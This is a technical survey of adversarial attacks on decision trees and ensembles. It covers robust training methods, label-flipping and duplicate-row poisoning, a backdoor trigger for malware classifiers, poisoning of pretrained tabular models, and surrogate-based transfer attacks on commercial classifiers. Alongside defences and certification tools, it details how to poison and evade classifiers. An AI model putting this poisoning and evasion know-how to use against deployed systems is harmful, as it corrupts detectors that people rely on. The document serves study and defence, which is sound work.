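In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) describe the attacker by a list of rules instead of a distance. Each rule names a feature, the values from which the attacker can change it, the size of the change and how much of the attacker's budget it uses. The attacker can combine rules until the budget runs out. In their wine-quality experiment, raising the alcohol level by 0.5 percentage points uses 20 units of budget and is allowed only when the level is below 11%. Reducing residual sugar by 0.25 grams per litre uses 30 units, so a budget of 50 allows one of each change.

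For each possible split, TREANT divides the examples into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. If the new leaves have the values $a$ and $b$, the loss under attack is

$$\sum_{\text{left}} \ell(a, y_i) + \sum_{\text{right}} \ell(b, y_i) + \sum_{\text{either}} \max\{\ell(a, y_i),\, \ell(b, y_i)\}.$$

If $\ell$ is convex, this sum is convex in $a$ and $b$, so a standard solver can find the best leaf values without going through every combination of moves.

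Calzavara and colleagues give an example with seven training points whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. A split sends the first three left and the rest right, but the attacker can push the third one right. Ordinary training sets the leaf values to −1 and 2, which gives a squared error of 2 without an attack and 5 with one. TREANT sets them to −1.5 and 1.6, which lowers the error under attack to 3.7.

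Growing the tree further can make it less secure. Suppose the algorithm splits the right leaf again, on a feature the attacker cannot change. The third example, which the algorithm placed there because of the attack, now shares a leaf with one of the 2s, and the best value for that leaf seems to be 1. But the attacker can do more damage by leaving the third example alone, so that it goes left and gets −1.5. The error under attack rises slightly, to 3.75.

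TREANT prevents this with a property called attack invariance. Whenever the algorithm assumes the attacker will send an example down one branch, it adds a constraint requiring later splits to keep that branch at least as damaging as the other. Here the third example must keep a squared error of at least 2.25 on the right, so the new leaf gets the value 1.5 and the total falls to 3.

The table shows the percentage of test examples that each method classified correctly against the strongest attacker on each dataset. All three methods trained their models to resist that attacker. TREANT's trees formed a random forest.

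| Dataset | Always predicting the commoner class | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting (four cases) | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 75 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 84.2 |
| Wine quality | 63 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 72.8 |
| Credit default | 78 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 80.9 |

TREANT's advantage is clear, though on the credit data it beat a classifier that always gives the same answer by only about three points. It also lost a little accuracy when there was no attack. In Calzavara and colleagues' results, robust splitting did better than adversarial boosting on the census data at a budget of 60, although they write that it was consistently worse. Robust splitting assumes an attacker who can change each feature by a fixed amount, so these rules and budgets put it at a disadvantage.

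### Boosted trees with a proven limit

None of these methods guarantees how an ensemble will perform on new inputs under attack. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) starts with boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split. Because each stump depends on only one feature, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can choose the worst value of each feature separately.

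Suppose an input in the positive class has the values 0.5 and 0.7, the budget is 0.2, and the ensemble has three stumps:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is $x_1$ at least 0.4? | 1 | −1 |
| Is $x_1$ at least 0.6? | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is $x_2$ at least 0.3? | 1 | −1 |

The attacker can move $x_1$ anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The first two stumps add up to −0.5 when $x_1$ is below 0.4, 1.5 when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.5 from 0.6 upwards. The third stump always gives 1, because $x_2$ cannot fall below 0.5. The lowest possible score is 0.5, so no attack within the budget can succeed. For $T$ stumps, this exact calculation takes time proportional to $T \log T$.

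Larger trees combine several features, which makes the exact calculation NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore use the simple lower bound that Chen and colleagues' verifier starts from. This bound adds up the lowest value the attacker can reach in each tree. In the example above, it gives −1 − 0.5 + 1 = −0.5, which is lower than the attacker can actually reach.

The training algorithm uses this limit to calculate the loss and chooses the splits of each new tree to reduce it. It then prunes the tree so that every addition lowers the limit on the total training loss. Training this way also brings the limit closer to the exact value. For ordinary trees that distinguish 2s from 6s, the limit on the error under attack was 100%, while the exact figure was 89.6%. For the robust trees, the limit was 4.1% and the exact figure 3.8%.

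Andriushchenko and Hein trained four kinds of boosted trees on the same eight datasets, using a different $L_\infty$ budget for most datasets. The table gives their average results.

| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.5% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial boosting | 8.0% | 21.5% |
| Robust splitting (four cases) | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| Proven limit | 7.0% | 12.8% |

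The new method had the lowest error under attack on all eight datasets. Robust splitting beat adversarial boosting on six of them, whereas adversarial boosting mostly did better in TREANT's tests. The two studies used different attackers, and TREANT's version of adversarial boosting trained on the most damaging examples available, while the version in this study found its examples by random search.

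In Chen and colleagues' tests on MNIST digits, robust training allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, almost five times the average change that fooled the ordinary ensemble. Robust trees can withstand changes this large because more than 80% of MNIST pixels are completely black or completely white. If the threshold for such a pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a change of 0.3 cannot push the pixel across it. Almost all the robust model's thresholds were in that range, while many of the ordinary model's were close to 0 or 1.

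### GROOT: a formula for the attacker's best move

TREANT runs a numerical solver for every possible split. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced this step with a formula in a method called GROOT. It scores splits by Gini impurity, the chance that two examples drawn at random from the same side, with replacement, have different labels. If only malicious examples move, the attacker does the most damage by sending

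$$x = \frac{L_0(R_1 + I_1) - L_1R_0}{L_0 + R_0}$$

of the movable ones to the left. $L_0$ and $R_0$ are the numbers of benign examples on the left and right, $L_1$ and $R_1$ are the malicious examples that must stay on each side, and $I_1$ is the number that can go either way.

Suppose 6 benign examples are on the left and 4 on the right, while 1 malicious example must stay left, 3 must stay right and 6 can move. The formula gives $x = 5$, which puts 6 malicious examples on the left and 4 on the right. Each side then has as many malicious examples as benign ones, so the split doesn't help separate the two classes. If $x$ isn't a whole number or exceeds the number of movable examples, the algorithm rounds or limits it.

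The model's owner can limit how far each feature may be raised or lowered, with a separate limit for each direction, and choose whether benign examples can be altered too. The owner can also set the share of attackers who will attempt evasion, so that the tree doesn't lose accuracy by defending against attacks that most malware authors never try.

Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Average accuracy under attack was 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% for robust splitting, 76.6% for TREANT and 76.9% for GROOT. So when the attacker has the same budget for every feature, the four-case shortcut lowers accuracy by only about two points. GROOT was about a hundred times as fast as TREANT. On the 4,601 emails that Globerson and Roweis had used, accuracy under attack was 34.0% with an ordinary tree and 87.4% with GROOT.

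### Optimal trees, and errors that no classifier can avoid

All these methods are greedy and can fail badly. For example, if an input is malicious when exactly one of two features is high, no single split separates the classes. A greedy method therefore finds no useful first split, although a tree with two levels could classify the data perfectly. GROOT and TREANT both failed on data of this kind.

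Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduce ROCT, which searches for the whole tree at once. An example counts as an error if the attacker can move it to any leaf with the wrong label. This rule already accounts for the attacker's best move, so the two-level problem of attacker and learner becomes a single minimization. A general-purpose solver can look for the features, thresholds and leaf labels that cause the fewest errors.

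Each method had 30 minutes on each of eight datasets, with three attack budgets per dataset. The best version of ROCT, which started from GROOT's tree and improved it, averaged 73.5% accuracy under attack, the highest of any method. But for most datasets, the solver could prove that a tree was optimal only up to depth 2. When it could prove this, GROOT usually came within 5% of the optimum on the training data. ROCT is most useful for datasets with up to a few thousand examples and tens of features.

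Vos and Verwer also worked out how well any classifier could do under attack. If the attacker can move a benign and a malicious example to the same point, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. A standard matching algorithm finds the largest number of such pairs that share no examples, which is the minimum number of errors.

In the GROOT experiments, ordinary trees did as well under attack as robust ones on a blood-donation dataset. This calculation later showed that with a budget of 0.1, no classifier could do better on that dataset than always predicting the more common class, so the dataset couldn't show a difference between the methods. The original explanation, from 2020, had been that some features had widely separated values.

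### Costs for security features

Limits on how far each feature can change are useful only if they reflect what attackers can do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than new hosting servers, and that removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. They rate the attacker's cost of raising and of lowering each feature, for example as negligible, low, medium or high, and training allows a wider range for changes that have a lower cost.

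Their algorithm takes the movable examples one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse, instead of checking four cases. It finds both errors in the earlier example that the four-case method got wrong. With an ordinary $L_\infty$ budget, fooling their boosted trees required changes 1.25 times as large as fooling those from the four-case method, averaged over four datasets. For random forests, the changes had to be 1.7 times as large.

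Yizheng Chen and colleagues ran their main test on a detector of malicious links posted by Twitter spammers, training 19 robust models with different assumptions about costs. When the exact attack was adapted to minimize total cost, evading the best of these models cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary one. That figure depends on the researchers' own cost estimates and is the best of 19 results. Allowing larger changes during training usually lowered accuracy and raised false positives, but didn't always make the model more robust.

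### Choosing a method

In the table, the losses in accuracy for robust splitting and proven limits come from the same eight datasets. The training times for robust splitting, TREANT and GROOT come from the same 14 datasets.

| Method | Attacker | Guarantee | Accuracy lost without attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust splitting, Chen and colleagues | fixed change per feature | none | 0.7 points | similar to GROOT |
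| TREANT, Calzavara and colleagues | rules, costs and a budget | later splits don't undermine earlier ones on the training data | slight | about 100 times GROOT |
| Proven limit, Andriushchenko and Hein | fixed change per feature | limit on the error under attack | 1.5 points | grows with the square of the number of examples |
| GROOT, Vos and Verwer | separate limits per feature and direction | none | small | seconds |
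| ROCT, Vos and Verwer | separate limits per feature and direction | best tree of a given depth on the training data, if the solver finishes | – | 30 minutes allowed |
| Cost-aware, Yizheng Chen and colleagues | limits based on estimated costs | none | grows with the assumed changes | – |

The lack of a guarantee matters less for a single tree, because its owner can check every leaf that an attacker could reach from a given input. For an ensemble, the owner can run a separate verifier after training, but this takes more time. In the mid-2020s, researchers were still working to make both training and verification more efficient. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) addresses training, and cites a 2024 paper by Matsunaga and Yoshimura on verifying tree ensembles.

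## Poisoning decision trees and random forests

Training methods for robust trees protect against altered inputs, but they rely on sound training labels and features. An attacker who can change the training data can still make a tree learn bad splits. Researchers took much longer to find a good way to do this for trees than for SVMs, because trees have no gradient to follow.

Tests on forests therefore relied on attacks that ignore how trees learn. Most flipped labels at random. Two others, Entropy and K-Medoids, choose which labels to flip by a score and by clustering the examples, respectively, regardless of the classifier. In *Timber!*, Calzavara and colleagues presented what they describe as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees. Their attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and can flip up to $k$ labels but cannot change features.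 It is an availability attack because it aims to lower overall accuracy.

### Entropy and information gain

A tree-learning algorithm chooses the split that best separates the labels, so the attacker has to know how a flipped label affects that choice. The usual measure starts from entropy. If a share $p$ of the examples in a set $D$ is positive, the entropy is

$$H(D) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

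It is 0 when all the labels are the same and 1 when the classes are equally common. The information gain of a split is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two sides, weighted by their sizes:

$$G = H(D) - \frac{|D_L|}{|D|}H(D_L) - \frac{|D_R|}{|D|}H(D_R).$$

A split of eleven training examples might send 4 positives and 1 negative to the left, and 2 positives and 4 negatives to the right. The entropy is 0.99 for the whole set, 0.72 on the left and 0.92 on the right, so the information gain is 0.99 − (5/11 × 0.72) − (6/11 × 0.92) = 0.16.

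The gain depends only on the number of examples of each class on each side of the split, so a single flip can change it in at most four ways, however many examples there are.

| Flip | Left (+, −) | Right (+, −) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.16 |
| A positive on the left | 3, 2 | 2, 4 | 0.05 |
| The negative on the left | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 0.44 |
| A positive on the right | 4, 1 | 1, 5 | 0.31 |
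| A negative on the right | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 0.07 |

Two of the flips make the split look better, and the other two make it look worse, which may let a different split rank above it.

### How Timber chooses labels

As with SVMs, there are far too many possible sets of label flips to try them all. A greedy attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the tree each time, then keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most and repeats the process on the poisoned data. Paudice and colleagues used such a search on small datasets. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, the search can require training up to 2.5 million trees.

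Most of that work is unnecessary. One flipped label seldom changes the split at the top of a tree, because the algorithm chooses that split using all the examples. It is more likely to change a split lower down, where there are fewer examples. Timber therefore identifies in advance the examples whose labels could be flipped without changing a node's split, and calls them stable at that node.

Suppose the split above has only one alternative, which divides the same eleven examples into a first group of 3 positive and 1 negative and a second group of 3 positive and 4 negative, for a gain of 0.07. Two of the four positives on the left of the original split are in the second group. Flipping the label of either one lowers the gain of the original split to 0.05 and raises that of the alternative to 0.15, so the algorithm would switch to the alternative, and these two examples are not stable. The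 other two positives are in the first group. Flipping either of those also lowers the original split's gain to 0.05, but it lowers the alternative's to 0.003, so the original split stays in place and these two examples are stable.

The algorithm computes the gain of every possible split during training anyway, so adding up to four more numbers per split costs little. The attack then runs as follows:

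1. Train a tree on the current labels and mark the stable examples at each node.
2. For each example the attacker could flip, follow its path down from the root to the first node where it is not stable.
3. Flip its label, retrain only the part of the tree below that point, and measure the accuracy.
4. Keep the flip that lowers accuracy most, then repeat from step 1 until $k$ labels have changed.

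In Calzavara and colleagues' illustration, a decision tree has 1,000 training examples, and its root tests whether the first feature is at most 10. Flipping the label of the example (8, 6) doesn't change that test, and the example goes left, so the flip doesn't affect the right side of the tree. If the flip changes the next test on the left, the attacker has to rebuild only a sub-tree with 400 examples.

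Timber retrains sub-trees, which lets it find the same flips as the plain greedy search in less time. A faster version starts each round with the examples that require the least retraining and stops at the first flip that lowers accuracy by any amount.

For a random forest, the attacker marks the stable examples in each tree separately, then decides which examples to try first by averaging the amount of retraining each would require across the trees. The damage is measured as the drop in the whole forest's accuracy. Boosted trees are harder to attack this way because each tree depends on the earlier ones. A flip that changes an early tree also changes what all the later trees must learn, so little of the ensemble can be reused.

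### Speed and damage

Calzavara and colleagues attacked random forests trained on four datasets, which describe molecules (Musk2), wines, emails (Spambase) and breast tumours. The table gives the time needed to flip 10% of the training labels on a server running 16 threads, with a limit of ten hours.

| Dataset | Examples | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, stopping early | Timber, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
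| Musk2 | 6,598 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 6,497 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

The speedup depends on where the unstable nodes are. On Musk2 and Spambase, more than 60% of the examples required retraining on less than half of the data, on average. On Wine, fewer than 30% did, so Timber saved little time. On the smallest dataset, the marking took more time than it saved.

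The researchers measured damage mainly by the F1 score, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of positives the classifier finds, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of positives it misses. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit for the negatives the classifier gets right. With 10% of the labels flipped, Timber reduced the forest's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.39 on Musk2, from 0.98 to 0.58 on Wine, from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase and from 0.97 to 0.72 on the breast cancer data.

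Stopping the search early usually did less damage than running it in full. On Wine, it left the forest with a score of 0.70. On Musk2, however, it lowered the score to 0.34, further than the full search did. This can happen because both versions are greedy, and the best flip in one round doesn't always lead to the best combination of flips.

The drop on Musk2 looks smaller when measured by accuracy, which fell from 96% to 88%. Only 15% of the molecules in that dataset are positive, and the attacker flipped only positive labels, so flipping 10% of all labels meant flipping about two thirds of the positive ones. The accuracy and F1 score together imply that the poisoned forest still found about a quarter of the positives. On Wine, 10% of all labels amounts to about 40% of the positive ones. An owner who checked the class proportions before training would probably notice either attack.

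The advantage over simpler attacks was smaller than these drops suggest. On Musk2, the Entropy rule lowered the score to 0.49 within seconds, without knowledge of the training algorithm. Calzavara and colleagues excluded random flips from the comparison because these did little harm at these budgets.

The forests were also small, with 7 to 15 trees, whereas PDFrate has 1,000. Calzavara and colleagues trained them without bootstrap sampling, the step that gives each tree its own random sample of the training set. Every flipped label therefore reached every tree. Neither choice is typical of forests in use, and the experiments don't show how well Timber would work against a large forest trained with bootstrap sampling.

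### Relabelling and bagging

Calzavara and colleagues tested two defences. One, from Paudice and colleagues, relabels examples whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. The other, bagging, trains many classifiers on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by voting. For each defence, they chose the settings with the best F1 score on validation data. The table shows the results for the version of Timber that stops early, again with 10% of labels flipped.

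| Dataset | Clean data | Poisoned | With relabelling | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On average over the four datasets and both versions of the attack, each defence raised the poisoned forest's score by about 0.15 but left it 0.16 or 0.17 below the original. Only the breast cancer classifier recovered almost fully. The classes in that dataset are so easy to tell apart that a tree with a single split scores 0.95. On Musk2, most of the positive examples had the wrong label, which is when neighbours are least reliable.

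The bagging method averages out mistakes and also limits how many classifiers a poisoned example can affect. It assigns examples to subsets with a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters them evenly. With 40 subsets that each contain 2.5% of the data, an example belongs to just one. If the rule ignores the label, flipping the label doesn't move the example to another subset, so the flip can change only one classifier's vote.

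Suppose 31 of the 40 classifiers label an email as spam and 9 label it as legitimate. An attacker who flips ten training labels can corrupt at most ten subsets, so the vote is at worst 21 to 19 and the email is still classified as spam. An eleventh flip could produce a tie. This guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, including trees, whichever labels the attacker picks.

But this guarantee covers very few label flips. Even a unanimous vote among 40 classifiers is safe against only 19, while the attack on Musk2 flipped more than 500 labels. The guarantee does not apply to that many flips, and any accuracy that bagging recovered came from the averaging. Using more subsets can certify more flips, but each classifier then learns from less data. With 40 subsets, each Musk2 classifier already has only about 130 training examples.

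### Proving that a prediction would have been the same

An owner can also train a decision tree as usual and try to prove that its prediction doesn't depend on the poison. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) consider an attacker who may have added up to $n$ examples to the training set, where the owner doesn't know which ones. A prediction is safe if it would stay the same after removing any $n$ or fewer training examples and retraining.

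Their small example has 13 points on a line, coloured black or white, and a tree with one split. The best split puts 7 white and 2 black points on the left and 4 black points on the right. The owner wants to know whether the value 5, which goes left and is classified as white, would still be classified as white if two of the points came from an attacker. Checking every possibility means training 92 trees. With 1,000 points, ten of them possibly from an attacker, it would mean training about $10^{23}$ trees.

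Their tool, Antidote, handles all these training sets at once by tracking counts. Whichever two points the owner removes, the same split remains one of the best. On the left, the share of white points is 7/9 before any removal. Removing two white points lowers it to 5/7, or 0.71, and removing both black points raises it to 1. White keeps its majority in every case, so the prediction for 5 does not change.

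Even in a larger tree, a single input follows only one path, so Antidote never has to construct the rest. At each node, it computes the lowest and highest score that each possible split could have after up to $n$ removals. If the ranges of several splits overlap, any of them might be the best, so Antidote has to follow them all.

Following many splits separately takes a lot of time and memory. The tool can merge them instead, but a merged description also includes training sets that could never occur. In an example from Drews and colleagues, merging two sets of five points, each with at most one removal, gives a set of nine points with up to five removals. Merging can therefore prevent the tool from proving that a safe prediction is safe, but it never leads to a false proof.

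The tests of Antidote used decision trees of depth 1 to 4. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 13,007 training examples, a tree of depth 2 was 97.6% accurate. Antidote proved 38 of 100 test predictions safe against 64 added examples, or about 0.5% of the training set, and took around 13 minutes per prediction. For one image of a 7, it proved the prediction safe against 192 added examples in 90 seconds.

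The results below are for a tree of depth 3, 64 added examples, and a simpler version of the same images in which every pixel is black or white.

| Method | Predictions proved safe, out of 100 | Average time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits merged | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
| Splits kept separate | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |

At depth 4, the more precise method took over 15 minutes on average. A forest of deep trees is well beyond its reach.

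This proof works on the training set as it is, including any poison, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues' limit for linear classifiers requires clean data. It shows only that the attacker didn't change the prediction, which may still be wrong for other reasons. It covers added examples but not flipped labels, so it doesn't protect against Timber. To cover a flipped label, the owner would have to compare the tree with one trained on the corrected example, but Antidote only considers leaving the example out.

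### Random noise and a single well-placed copy

Random label errors often reduce a random forest's accuracy only slightly. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping up to 20% of the labels on MNIST lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points, and linear classifiers lost more. The majority vote within each leaf gives some protection. If a leaf contains 20 examples of one class and each label flips with a probability of 20%, the chance that the wrong label gains a majority is less than 1 in 1,000. If the flip probability is 40%, that chance rises to about 13%.

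*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Its random forest was very accurate on clean data, but accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. The forest was less robust than an SVM, while a gradient boosting model held up well. Tree depth may partly explain why such studies disagree. Trees grown until every leaf is pure can end up with one example per leaf, so no majority within the leaf can correct a wrong label.

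An attacker with a particular target can exploit this directly. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced one to five training rows with exact copies of a target row, each given the wrong label. The paper mainly tested TabPFN and TabICL, large pretrained models that read labelled rows at prediction time instead of training on them. For comparison, Alparslan trained a random forest, a logistic regression and CatBoost (a boosted-tree system) on the same poisoned data. Each of the 30 datasets had between 432 and 2,400 training rows, so the copies made up at most 1.2% of the rows.

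The random forest's prediction for the target row almost always flipped. CatBoost's flipped about as often as those of the pretrained models, TabICL and TabPFN. One copy was enough to flip TabICL's prediction in 53% of cases and TabPFN's in 65%, and three copies were enough in nearly all cases. Logistic regression's prediction hardly ever flipped, because its weights depend on all the rows together and a few copies barely change them.

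Bootstrap sampling leaves a random forest vulnerable to a single mislabeled copy of the target in its training data. Each row gets into about 63% of the trees. The copy has the same features as the target, so the two land in the same leaf. If the trees grow until their leaves are pure, that leaf has the wrong label in every tree that drew the copy, so about 63% of the trees, a majority, vote for the wrong class. With three copies, 95% of the trees draw at least one.

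Voting protects a forest against scattered errors but not against a single well-placed error. Hashed bagging with 40 subsets would confine the poisoned copy to a single vote. Requiring at least ten examples in each leaf would also let genuine neighbours outvote it, but would make the tree coarser.

Alparslan compared the attack with a control in which the copies had the correct label. The correctly labelled copies changed almost no predictions, so the flips came from the wrong label and not from the duplication. Performance on other rows hardly changed in either case, so an owner who monitors overall performance would not notice the attack. Alparslan chose exact copies for their simplicity, but an owner can easily find them by searching the data for duplicates of a row before predicting its label. The comparison does not show whether near-copies that escape such a search would work as well,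 but a tree gives the same answer throughout a leaf, so an attacker probably has some room to vary the copies.

### Poisoned malware feeds

The copying attack requires control of the label, which attackers who submit files to a malware-analysis service usually lack. Severi and colleagues (2021) designed a backdoor that works without this control and tested it on several kinds of classifier, including boosted trees, in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The attacker puts the trigger, a combination of feature values, into harmless programs, which are correctly labeled "benign". A classifier trained on these programs can then label malware with the same trigger as benign.

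Severi and colleagues chose the trigger using methods that estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's decisions. These methods need no gradient and work on trees as well as neural networks. The attack was effective on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, and the defences they tried did not completely prevent it.

A cruder attack reuses files made for evasion. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the attacker altered malicious and harmless programs to fool a detector, then added them to the training data of a boosted-tree malware classifier. The attacker didn't know what else the data contained and aimed to cause errors of any kind. At a poisoning fraction of 10%, the damage varied greatly with the tool used to alter the files, so a file that evades detection isn't necessarily an effective poison.

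## Attacks carried over from one classifier to another

An attacker who can't inspect a classifier can compute an attack on a surrogate and hope that it transfers to the real target.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of carried-over attack. In the first, the attacker knows the type of classifier but has to collect other data to train a substitute. In the second, the attacker uses a substitute of a different type, either because the real one is unknown or because computing an attack on it is too hard. Šrndić and Laskov used the second kind when they attacked PDFrate, a random forest, with an SVM as the substitute.

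### Transfer between five kinds of classifier

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five classifiers on all ten MNIST digits: a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. They computed adversarial images for each classifier and counted how many the others misclassified.

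For most of the classifiers they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x, y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst change within an $L_\infty$ budget. The attack on the SVM moved the image against the weights of its correct class.

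The decision tree needed a different method. The attacker starts at the leaf that the input reaches and goes up one question at a time until the other side of a question contains a leaf with a different label. The attacker then changes the features so that the input reaches that leaf. In the credit example, the last question for the 30-year-old applicant was whether the applicant is older than 26.5. Answering "no" leads to a refusal, so the attack changes the age to 26. The attack doesn't check whether another leaf would need a smaller change, though in practice it altered very few pixels.

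The SVM misclassified 91% of the images made to fool the logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87% of them. The tree was the easiest target overall, with error rates of 47% to 89% depending on which classifier the images were made to fool. The neural network's error rates ranged from 1% to 38%. A vote among all five classifiers was wrong on up to 44% of the images.

Attacks also transferred between classifiers of the same type trained on separate sets of 10,000 images. For logistic regression, more than 94% transferred.

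The changes were large, since $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is a quarter of the range from black to white. But images computed on the tree changed about a tenth as much in total as those computed on the neural network, the logistic regression or the SVM, so the matrix can't show which classifier makes the best surrogate.

### Copying a commercial classifier

Papernot and colleagues then attacked classifiers that they had trained through the automated services of Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST training set, and each service returned a classifier with an accuracy of about 92%. The attack used only the labels that the service gave to submitted images:

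1. Submit 100 images and train a surrogate on the labels.
2. Make a copy of each image, moved slightly in a direction given by the gradient of the surrogate's output.
3. Submit the copies, add them to the training set with the labels they get, and train the surrogate again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then compute adversarial images on the surrogate with FGSM.

The training set doubles with each repetition, so three repetitions take 800 queries and six take 6,400. Another version reduces the total for six repetitions to 2,000 by copying only 400 randomly chosen images per repetition after the third. It also occasionally reverses the direction of the steps. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each service misclassified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

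| Service | Surrogate | 800 queries | 2,000 queries | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | neural network | 87.4 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| Amazon | logistic regression | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| Google | neural network | 84.5 | 91.6 | 97.2 |
| Google | logistic regression | 88.9 | 97.7 | 92.1 |

Amazon's documentation describes its model as a logistic regression, which explains why a logistic regression surrogate worked so well against it after only 800 queries. Google didn't disclose its method. Adding the adversarial images to Google's training data hardly helped, because a new surrogate produced images that the retrained classifier misclassified 94% of the time after three repetitions.

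The services would have misclassified about 8% of the images without any attack. The attackers also knew the features and had images from the same collection as the training data. Someone attacking a private fraud detector might not have this knowledge or data.

Decision trees were much harder to copy this way. A neural network surrogate agreed with the tree on 49% to 63% of test images, and a logistic regression surrogate on at most 42%. Yet the tree was the easiest classifier to fool with adversarial images made using models trained on the original data. The difficulty of copying a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists evasion.

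### When an attack transfers

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) explained transfer geometrically. It found that adversarial examples occupy a connected region with about 25 dimensions, and that two models' regions are more likely to overlap when those regions have more dimensions.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave an explanation that covers both evasion and poisoning. Suppose the attacker has an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ and moves the input along the gradient of the surrogate's loss. For a small change, the target's loss then rises by about

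$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell\rVert\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\nabla_x\,\ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The size of the target's gradient limits what any attacker can achieve, and the cosine is the share of that limit the surrogate provides.

The table shows how attacks computed on each of four surrogates affect a linear target with weights (3, 4), when the input has a signed score of 0.6 and the attack budget is 0.13.

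| Surrogate's weights | Cosine | Score lost | New signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), same as the target | 1 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first two attacks succeed and the other two fail, although the target is the same each time.

The third factor is how much the loss at a given input varies between surrogates trained on different samples of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may find an input that works only because of quirks in one sample. For the same reason, an input that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to transfer than one that barely crosses its boundary.

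The same reasoning applies to poisoning, where the gradient is that of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned example.

### The effect of regularization

Demontis and colleagues tested this on MNIST 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images for the target and another 5,900 for the surrogate. They trained each type of classifier with weak and with strong regularization, which for the linear SVM meant $C = 100$ and $C = 0.01$.

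Weakly regularized targets had larger gradients and made more errors under direct attack. This held for linear and RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge regression and neural networks. Every p-value was below 0.01, which with ten repetitions means the result came out the same way each time. Strongly regularized models made better surrogates, again with p-values below 0.01 for all five types. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. An attacker who knows nothing about the target should therefore start with a simple, strongly regularized surrogate.

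*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) offers some support for using simple surrogates. Its attacks computed on a logistic regression fooled LLM-based traffic classifiers 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.1% for those computed on boosted trees.

Weakly regularized targets were again more vulnerable to poisoning, but the best surrogate usually had about as much regularization as the target. On a smaller face-recognition dataset, the surrogate's regularization made no significant difference. A gradient attack with full knowledge of the model isn't always the worst case either. Some poison computed on a surrogate did more damage than poison computed on the target itself, because a smoother surrogate can help the search avoid poor local optima.

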